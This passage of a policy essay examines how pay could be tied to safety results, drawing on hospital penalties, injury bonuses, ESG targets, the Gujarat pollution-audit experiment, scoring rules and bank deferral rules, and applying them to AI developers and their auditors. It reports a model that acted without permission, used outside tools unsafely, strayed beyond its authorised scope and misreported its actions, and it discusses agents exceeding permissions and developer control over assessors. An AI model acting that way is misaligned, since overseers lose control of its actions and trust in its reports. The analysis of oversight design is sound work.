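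California's disclosure rules would be easy to copy. The state's utilities commission requires large utilities to publish up to ten years of data on each safety measure, identify the measures that affect managers' pay and describe their controls against bias. Outsiders can then check whether a company chose only measures on which it was already improving.

### Medicare's penalties for hospitals

Since October 2014, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has penalised hospitals for "hospital-acquired conditions", which are harms that patients suffer during treatment, including several kinds of infection. Each year it ranks hospitals on a combined score and cuts payments to the worst quarter by 1%, which costs them more than $300 million in total.

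*Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) examined infections after two targeted operations, hysterectomies and colon surgery. It compared the change in their infection rates after the penalties began with the change for operations that carried no penalty. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes infection rates equally in both groups. None of the eight main comparisons, which used four control groups for each targeted operation, showed a statistically significant effect.

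The estimates were fairly imprecise. In one comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change in infections after colon surgery ran from 3 fewer to 10 more per 1,000 patients. The method would also miss any improvement that spread to the control operations, such as surgeons washing their hands more carefully before every operation.

Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US*, compared hospitals on either side of the penalty cutoff, which should have been similar apart from the penalty. Being penalised was not associated with a significant later change in hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths. The comparison tests whether losing money makes a hospital improve, but it can't show whether the threat of a penalty had already improved hospitals on both sides of the cutoff.

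A study of Michigan hospitals also found no additional improvement in safety. Its lead author, Kyle Sheetz, suggested that one reason is that preventing falls may have nothing to do with preventing bloodstream infections, so a hospital needs a separate plan for each part of its score (quoted in U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes*). However, Wood, Beauvais and colleagues (2024) found significant reductions across 2,896 hospitals, although Gai points out that they had little data from before the programme.

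The design of the penalty may explain some of the disappointing results. A small change in performance doesn't affect the penalty for a hospital far on either side of the cutoff for the worst quarter. Medicare also changed its calculations, often after the period it was measuring had ended. Gai cites research that found these changes affected penalties more than hospitals' own performance did. A hospital that can't predict the formula has less reason to spend money on improving its score.

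### Better care or better coding?

Hospitals can reduce recorded harm by preventing infections or by changing how they describe them on bills. To tell which happened, researchers need a record that does not affect payment. In 2008, for example, Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain conditions that arose during a patient's stay.

*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) found that the nonpayment rule had no measurable effect on two kinds of catheter infection, using cases that hospitals' own specialists had identified for a national monitoring system. Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues (2015) looked at Medicare bills instead and found an immediate fall in the rates at which hospitals billed for such infections, but warned that this might reflect coding rather than better outcomes for patients. Together, the studies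 suggest that the rule changed how hospitals filled in their bills more than how they cared for patients.

The choice of billing codes can also change a researcher's conclusion. When Gai counted colon-surgery infections using one alternative set of codes, the 2014 programme appeared to prevent 5 to 8 infections per 1,000 patients. Gai doubts this result because that set omits several codes that earlier studies used to identify infections.

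Tying pay to safety can penalize honest recording. Tosic, Black and O'Connor note in *Engaging clinicians and managers early on Hospital Acquired Complications (HAC)* that Australia's best hospitals may appear to have many complications because they record them best. The three work for a company that sells services in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but an AI developer faces the same problem when better monitoring raises its incident count.

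### Do bonuses make workers hide injuries?

Many employers reward whole groups of workers for a low injury rate. Suppose each of 20 workers receives $500 if nobody reports an injury that month. A worker who sprains a wrist may well decide not to report it, because reporting it would cost that worker $500 and the other 19 a total of $9,500.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence on safety incentives in 2012. Its survey found that 22% of American manufacturers gave bonuses for low injury rates and 14% rewarded behaviour, such as suggesting a safety improvement, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012).

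Experts expected bonuses for low injury rates to discourage reporting. According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012), they thought the danger was greatest when injuries were minor or easy to hide, rewards were large and colleagues would lose the reward too. But GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) identified only six studies of safety incentives. Two of them examined injury reporting, and neither found a relationship between it and the incentives.

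A later survey of about 1,000 apprentice carpenters suggests that punishment discourages injury reporting more than bonuses do. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) found that reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined injured workers, and found little evidence that bonuses by themselves made a difference. Fewer than half of the apprentices said that workers on their site reported injuries all or most of the time. The survey can't prove that discipline caused the lower reporting, since employers who punish injured workers may discourage reporting in other ways too.

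Regulators acted before the evidence was settled. David Michaels, who led OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, objected to "bonuses for managers that drive down injury rates", as quoted by Downs and Conn. In 2018 the agency clarified that employers could pay bonuses for low injury rates if they also took steps to protect reporting, such as rewarding workers who identify hazards and checking whether staff feel free to report injuries. These steps are sensible even if the average bonus does little damage, because they cost little and whoever pays the bonus usually can't see unreported injuries.

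### The dispute over social targets

Companies also tie executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which include safety, carbon emissions and staff diversity. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined this practice at the large American companies in the S&P 100 index and made two main criticisms. The targets cover only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so executives may neglect everything else. Outsiders can also rarely check whether the targets are demanding, so boards can use them to pay executives more.

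Other researchers have found that companies with such targets do improve. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied companies in the larger S&P 500 index from 2004 to 2013, when the share using social or environmental pay criteria rose from 12% to 37%. After companies adopted the criteria, their emissions fell, and their green patents and market value rose. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) also found better environmental and social results in an international sample, but no improvement in financial performance.

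These studies can compare a company with itself before and after it adds a target to its bonus plan, which controls for lasting differences between companies. But boards choose when to add a target, and a board that has just decided to close a coal plant may add an emissions target in the same year. Emissions would then have fallen even without the bonus. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish how much of the improvement the pay terms caused.

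The contracts give more reason for doubt. In *All Hat and No Cattle?*, Efing, Ehmann and colleagues (2024) found that most ESG measures at the European companies they studied were largely discretionary, had very small weights and added little to the variation in executives' pay. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) found that only about 2% of large US companies that disclosed their results had missed all of their ESG targets, while about 22% had missed all of their financial targets.

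A small weight on an easy target creates almost no financial incentive. Suppose an executive's annual bonus is $2 million and 10% of it depends on a safety target (the numbers are again invented). If the company would meet the target 95% of the time without extra effort and 98% of the time with it, the extra effort earns the executive $6,000 on average. If such a target has any effect, it is probably because staff learn from it what the board cares about, or because executives dislike missing a target in public.

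### What carries over to AI

The drilling evidence is probably the most relevant to AI developers because it distinguishes common, minor harms from rare disasters. A developer's chatbot could give fewer offensive answers each year while the developer's control over its AI agents gets worse. The equivalent of a drilling crew's response to a kick would be how quickly staff notice and stop an agent that exceeds its permissions. A payer can test this by staging such incidents.

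Transocean's payout scale would not work for AI incidents. The company's 2010 injury rate corresponds to about 150 recordable injuries, so a 10% improvement meant about 15 fewer. For an AI developer with four serious incidents a year, a 10% improvement would be less than one incident. Even a drop from four to two may be luck, as the earlier calculations on rare events showed.

Medicare's ranking would not work well for AI developers either. Medicare can compare thousands of hospitals that treat similar patients, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. If four companies were ranked, one would always be in the worst quarter and pay the penalty, even if all four had improved greatly.

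Injuries also have a decades-old legal definition, and an injured person may see a doctor or complain to a union. An AI agent that breaks its rules inside a test may leave no victim, and companies are still deciding what to call such an event. If hospitals could change their infection counts by coding cases differently under long-established medical categories, AI developers will have much more room to change their incident counts. A payer would need to set the definition before the measurement period begins and obtain a second record of incidents that doesn't affect pay.

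AI developers have one advantage over drilling companies and hospitals. Their systems can automatically record nearly everything an agent does, and an outsider could examine a random sample of those records months later, whereas a sprained wrist that a worker didn't report leaves no such record. But the sample is useful only if the developer cannot edit the logs or decide which ones to keep.

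## What should an auditor's pay depend on?

An auditor's job is to report accurately, even when the news is bad, so measures of a system's safety are poor evidence of how well the auditor worked. If red-team testers report no problems, the system may be strong, but the testers may also have been lazy or withheld what they found.

A contingent fee pays an auditor more for some conclusions than for others, which gives the auditor a reason to reach the better-paid ones. Paying for each alleged fault is no better than paying for a favourable verdict. An auditor who earns $10,000 per fault can report one weakness as five, or describe a harmless quirk as a danger. The developer then wastes time on false alarms, and readers learn to ignore the auditor's warnings.

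Financial auditing has long had rules against auditors having a financial stake in the outcome. Under Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not consider accountants independent if they audit a company for a contingent fee or own its shares. In AI, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that no payment to an outside assessor ever depends on the results.

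### A flat fee can hide a contingent one

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each engagement, and the developer is 90% likely to hire the auditor again after a favourable report but 50% likely after a critical one. (These numbers are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.) A favourable report then raises the auditor's expected profit from the next engagement alone by $80,000, even if the contract specifies a flat fee.

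Auditors who take no money can face the same pressure, because an organisation set up to study advanced AI can do little without access to the models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers submit to evaluations voluntarily, and that evaluators may avoid findings that could cost them access to the next model.

Credit ratings offer some evidence of this pressure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites a study of a single agency, where the team that monitored old ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business.

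Reformers have mostly left this pressure in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so an agency's fee no longer depended on whether the client liked the rating, but its fees from future work still could. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of its 2002 accounting reforms.

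An auditor who owns shares in the audited company has a simpler conflict of interest, since a bad report could lower their value. The prospect of selling the auditing firm to that company can create a similar conflict. According to a news report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal is reassuring, but the owners of any small firm that assesses a rich potential buyer have a reason to stay on good terms with that buyer.

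Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they assess, and OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between the industry and an auditor in either direction.

### Who could pay instead

Money for AI evaluation now comes mostly from philanthropy and the developers themselves. In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may approve everything, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry body that collects a levy.

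They consider insurers especially promising because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. However, the policy limit caps that loss. An insurer that covers at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for better information about the larger accident. Customers have a different problem, since each can wait for another to pay for the audit.

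A levy avoids both problems, and it could be small. A 0.1% levy on the $33 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would raise $33 million from one company. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute at £66 million, and estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of advanced AI.

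The paper recommends none of these models over the others, because there is little evidence about how well they work. It does recommend an "auditor of auditors", a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose work is evaluating AI systems. They therefore stand to benefit if auditing grows, but the proposed body would also supervise their employers.

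Evaluators have begun to set their own standards. Eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the minimum conditions under which an evaluator should operate. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This will help readers judge how much control OpenAI had over the work, though disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

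### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons each year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. The rules limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

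But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample contained 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose about half for the new system, which had four parts:

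- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
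- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

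| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Many auditors reported figures only slightly below the limit, presumably because very low figures would have attracted more suspicion. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

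Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new system, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the experiment. Comparing each firm's readings with the back-checks gave a less certain estimate (a p-value of 0.12), probably because far fewer readings had a back-check.

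About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, citing the plants' long records of violations.

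Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over. An honest AI audit will likewise change a developer's behaviour only if somebody acts on its findings.

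Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including one about the monetary value of pollution's harm.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

The researchers introduced the first three parts together because the sample was too small to test them separately. The parts also depend on each other. If only the fee had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money, or handed some of it back to the plant, and gone on inventing readings. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. With random assignment at the old price, the fee would not have covered the cost of taking measurements.

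In the earlier AI example, if a favourable report earns the auditor an extra $80,000 and the payer back-checks one report in five, an auditor caught lying must lose at least $400,000, or two engagements' profit, to make lying unprofitable. If someone else assigns the next auditor, the auditor no longer gains the $80,000, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

There is some separate evidence on the bonus, which began at the start of the second year. Auditors' pollution readings under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old system, interrupting a steady decline. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus worked, but acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than an experiment's. At about the same time, they had shown auditors how the bonus formula worked by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings. Learning that their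 readings were being scored could have made auditors more careful even without the money.

The bonus formula would need changes before anyone copied it. As published, it averages the signed differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so an auditor who understated one pollutant and overstated another by the same amount could appear perfectly accurate. Averaging the sizes of the differences would fix this.

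Higher pay alone was probably not enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously invented readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant to do the work properly, but earn only 21,000 more. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials were reasonably likely to face an audit.

Audits would be easier to back-check in AI than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, whereas a factory's emissions can change between the audit and the back-check. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing similar work, but AI has only a handful of evaluators, with different skills, and a lottery might assign evaluators who specialize in deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning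 auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn about a client, which seems sensible for AI too.

### Paying for accuracy when the truth comes later

Pollution can be measured again within days, but an auditor of an AI system often has to predict something, such as whether a serious flaw will come to light in the next year. The payer can then ask for a probability and base part of the fee on how good the prediction turns out to be. A formula that gives the auditor the highest expected pay for an honest answer is called a proper scoring rule. One of the oldest comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts:

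pay = F − K(o − q)²

Here F is a fixed fee, K sets the size of the stakes and q is the probability that the auditor reports. The outcome o is 1 if the flaw comes to light and 0 if it does not. If the auditor really believes that the probability is p, the expected deduction is

K[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

The auditor can change only the second term, which is zero when q equals p, so honesty is the best policy.

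Suppose K is $100,000 and the auditor believes there is a 30% chance of a flaw. An honest report gives an expected deduction of $21,000. Reporting 5% to please the developer, or 55% to seem vigilant, raises it to $27,250. The rule penalises understating the risk as much as an equally large overstatement, which a contingent fee can never do.

The same rule rewards careful work. Suppose a thorough test has a one-in-three chance of leaving the auditor with an 80% estimate of the probability of a flaw, and otherwise leaves the auditor with a 5% estimate. Running the test cuts the expected deduction from $21,000 to $8,500, so the auditor gains if the test costs less than $12,500.

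But scoring rules cannot replace independence. Reporting 5% instead of 30% costs the auditor $6,250 on average, far less than the $80,000 that a favourable report was worth in the earlier example. K would have to be about $1.3 million for the expected loss to outweigh the $80,000.

### Why this fails for rare events

Suppose an auditor believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening but reports 0.1%. With K at $100,000, the lie costs the auditor only about $36 on average. For the lie to cost $6,250, K would have to be more than $17 million. The auditor would owe nearly all of that if the catastrophe happened, and few auditors could pay it.

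Another proper scoring rule deducts an amount based on the logarithm of the probability that the auditor gave to what actually happened. It is far more sensitive to small probabilities, and with the same K the lie would cost the auditor about $4,100 on average. But in the 98% of cases without a catastrophe, an auditor who lied would still earn about $1,900 more than an honest one. In the other 2%, the deduction would be about $690,000 for the auditor who lied and $390,000 for the honest one, but this difference would matter little to an organisation that couldn't afford either amount.

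A good audit can also lower the auditor's score. If the auditor reports an 80% chance of a serious flaw, the developer may fix it before anyone exploits it, and the formula then counts the warning as a mistake. To avoid this, the payer could keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, have a second team attack it for a fixed time, and base the auditor's pay on how well the prediction matched the result. Break-ins in such tests are more common than real disasters, and the payer can observe them within weeks, but skill at predicting break-ins does not guarantee skill at predicting disasters.

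### Paying for a second opinion

Paying two auditors a bonus when they agree can leave them with no reason to work. Suppose 10% of systems have a serious flaw, and a careful auditor gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Two careful auditors who make independent mistakes will agree 82% of the time. An auditor who does no work and always reports "safe" will also agree with a careful colleague 82% of the time, because that is how often the colleague reports "safe". If both auditors do this, they will always agree and always get the bonus.

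The payer can correct for this by paying more when both auditors report a flaw, because a rare verdict is harder to match by guessing. In this example, that bonus should be about 4.6 times the bonus for agreeing that a system is safe. If careful work costs $20,000, the two bonuses are about $285,000 and $62,500, and a careful auditor can expect to earn about $71,000. But two auditors who secretly agreed to report a flaw every time would earn even more. The second auditor should therefore receive a flat fee and face back-checks too.

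Planting flaws is cheaper when it is possible. The payer could give the auditor several versions of a system, half of them containing a flaw the payer knows about. A careful auditor would judge 90% of the versions correctly, while one who guessed would judge half correctly. With a bonus of $50,000 for each correct judgment, the careful auditor would expect $45,000 per version, which would cover the $20,000 cost of careful work. Duflo and colleagues describe a similar contract proposed by Rahman (2012), in which the payer randomly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. The flaws must resemble real ones, as must the planted events that test a developer's monitoring, and the developer has to help create the flawed versions without telling the auditor which they are.

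A payer that can afford only a few back-checks should use most of them on favourable reports. A developer is willing to pay to contest a report that is too harsh, but has no reason to contest one that is too favourable.

### Bounties for findings

A bounty pays an outsider for finding a flaw. An auditor should never be paid per flaw, but a bounty is different because the finder gives no overall verdict, and the payer can reproduce the flaw before paying, so an invented one earns nothing.

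A fixed bounty still encourages testers to look for whatever is easiest to find. In a week, a tester might produce ten variations of a known trick, or try a new kind of attack that has a 20% chance of working. At $1,000 per finding, the variations earn $10,000 and the new attack earns $200 on average. If the payer treats all the variations as one finding and offers $20,000 for a new kind of attack, the variations earn $1,000 and the new attack earns $4,000 on average.

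An outsider should decide which attacks count as new, because a developer saves $19,000 each time it calls a new attack a variation. People who audit a system should not be able to claim bounties on it, because they could leave a flaw out of their report and collect the bounty later.

Bounties are a poor substitute for an audit. If nobody claims one, the system may be secure, or the reward may have been too small for skilled people to bother. Auditors have to report what they searched for and how hard they looked, even when they found nothing.

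### OpenAI's assessors

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump that includes outside auditing. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its new assessments to its commitment under the Accord to have its safety controls independently assessed.

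OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
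| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Payment seems to be the smaller problem. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it generally offers every outside assessor payment, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. thezvi considers Goodfire's assignment close to ordinary contract work, which is fair because the project's main readers work for the client. The project may improve safety, but outsiders should not treat it as an audit.

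OpenAI has more influence through its control of what the assessors see and publish. It approves the members of Transluce's team, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and give the complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, Transluce will tell the public nothing about the models that the public has no other way to examine.

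Apollo Research has similar terms. According to the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

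These terms are better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required written approval before an assessor published anything and treated the terms of the agreement as confidential. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain its conditions and limits is essential. If readers know that OpenAI removed something, they can at least trust the rest of the report less.

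They still fall well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo Research has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team and is not on an approved list, so an employee with something embarrassing to report will probably stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

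Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms partly so that a company cannot favour the auditors who ask for the least. Competition on terms could harm AI evaluation as competition on price harmed auditing in Gujarat. Apollo Research seems aware of the danger, since its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits it to helping prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations.

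The assignments also leave a large gap because none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, all closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may hold a grudge, but they know better than most outsiders where an assessor would need to look.

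None of the published terms includes a back-check. OpenAI could add one cheaply by letting Apollo Research examine part of the training run that METR is studying, with neither team seeing the other's results until both had finished. OpenAI could also commit now to the next round of access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report on OpenAI while negotiating access for the second.

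## How should the chosen measures be tied to a developer's pay?

A board that has chosen good measures still has to decide how the results affect pay. If a new model does well on most of its safety tests but badly on one, the board could reduce a bonus slightly, cancel it, hold back some pay until it has more evidence, or discuss the case and use its judgement.

### Bonuses and gates

A weighted bonus gives each measure a share of the payout, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. This is reasonable when the payer would accept that trade-off. For example, a company may not mind whether a team spends a week fixing flaws in a model's email tool or in its web browser. Weighted bonuses suit measures that improve by degrees and produce plenty of data, such as repair times. They work badly when a single weakness can make the whole system dangerous.

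In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model gave up less often on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

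The next table uses invented scores to show how a weighted bonus would have treated such a model.

| | Old model | New model | Minimum for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing hard tasks | 60 | 90 | none |
| Staying within scope | 92 | 85 | 90 |
| Reporting its actions honestly | 92 | 86 | 90 |
| Average | 81 | 87 | |

A bonus based on the average would go up even though the new model is worse on both safety tests. With a gate on each safety test, the company would not release the model, and nobody would earn a bonus for it.

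Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The test results therefore worked as a gate and stopped OpenAI from releasing a planned product. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the bar and decided whether the model had met it, and the news reports give no numerical threshold. Jain also said that safety decisions involve a trade-off, which suggests some judgement about how much bad behaviour to accept.

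Other developers could base similar gates on their existing safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of the companies' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare test results with them. A board could make bonuses depend on the same thresholds. Dutch financial law has a similar rule for bankers, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Effective Implementation of FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and Implementation Standards* (2021). At least half of their variable pay (pay beyond a fixed salary) must depend on non-financial criteria, and bad results on those criteria cancel out good financial ones.

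A gate suits a minimum condition that outsiders can check, such as complete monitoring of the most dangerous tests. It gives a team no reason to improve after passing comfortably, and little reason to try if it has no chance of passing. Retesting can also let an unsafe model pass by luck. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each time, five independent attempts give it a 41% chance of passing at least once. The payer should allow a new attempt only after the developer has changed the model, and use new questions each time.

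### Deductions for breaches

A deduction takes a stated amount from people's pay after an investigation finds that they broke a rule. It suits acts that a person or team controls, such as switching off monitoring, altering a test result or concealing an incident. An incident alone is a poor reason for a deduction, because careful teams have incidents too.

Mistaken findings are a serious problem when breaches are rare. Suppose 5% of staff break a rule each year, and a yearly check catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. About 39% of the people who lose pay would be innocent. If a stricter standard of proof catches only 40% of offenders but wrongly flags 0.2% of the innocent, that share falls to about 9%, but the deduction would have to be one and a half times as large to deter breaches equally well.

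Banks make deductions of this kind from the current year's bonus. In the Financial Stability Board's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024), only five of 23 jurisdictions reported serious difficulty with these deductions, though firms found it hard to decide on a fair amount. An AI company could agree on the amounts in advance. As with incidents, it should deduct much less from people who report their own breaches.

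### Deferred pay and clawback

A team could leave a flaw in a model's safeguards that nobody exploits until two years later, after the company has paid that year's bonus. Banks have the same problem with loans that look profitable at first. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, recommended that banks delay much of their senior staff's variable pay.

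The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) suggest deferring 40% to 60% of variable pay for senior executives and others who take large risks, and more than 60% for the most senior. The delay should last at least three years. Staff lose unvested pay if the bank or their part of it does badly. They must also promise not to use insurance or private trades to protect themselves from the loss.

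Bank regulators call it "malus" when a company cancels deferred pay before it vests, to distinguish it from clawback.

To see why the length of the delay matters, suppose careless work saves a team 30 but leaves a hidden flaw that careful work would have avoided. Each year the flaw stays hidden, it has a 20% chance of coming to light. If it does, the team loses whatever the company hasn't yet paid. The table shows how much pay must be deferred to make carelessness unprofitable.

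| When the company pays | Average share lost after careless work | Deferred pay needed |
|---|---|---|
| All after one year | 20% | 150 |
| A third after each of three years | 35% | 86 |
| All after three years | 49% | 61 |
| All after five years | 67% | 45 |

The bank standards allow pay to vest in instalments. In this example, holding all of it until the end of the third year instead reduces the amount needed by more than a quarter. But staff dislike waiting, and those who value money 10% less for each year of delay would treat $100,000 due in three years as worth about $73,000 now. The company would have to make up the difference.

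The bank rules need two changes before an AI company copies them. They cancel pay after financial losses, but a dangerous model can be very profitable, so an AI company should instead cancel pay when an independent investigator traces a safety failure to careless or dishonest work. The standards also recommend awarding more than half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments. Deferred cash would be better for AI staff, because deferred shares would give them another reason to want a higher share price.

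The banking evidence is more about whether companies use these tools than whether the tools prevent harm. Only three jurisdictions told the Financial Stability Board that cancelling unvested pay was very difficult. Recovering money already paid, known as clawback, was the hardest tool to use, because labour laws may protect that money, lawsuits can last for years and former employees are hard to pursue. Firms at a workshop in July 2024 broadly agreed that clawback was "overrated", although one said that it had won such cases in court. An AI company should therefore hold the money back rather than count on recovering it later.

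Several banks failed in 2023, fourteen years after the standards appeared, and the Financial Stability Board blamed poor risk management and pay often linked to short-term profits. Nobody knows how banks would have behaved without deferral, so the failures do not show that it has no effect. Regulators also introduced the standards alongside stricter capital rules, so any improvement since 2009 could have come from either.

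Competition for staff can also weaken deferral, because a rival can replace the deferred pay that a researcher would lose by leaving. The Financial Stability Board wanted the same standards to apply across the major financial centres, and AI companies would probably need a common rule too.

### Leaving it to the board

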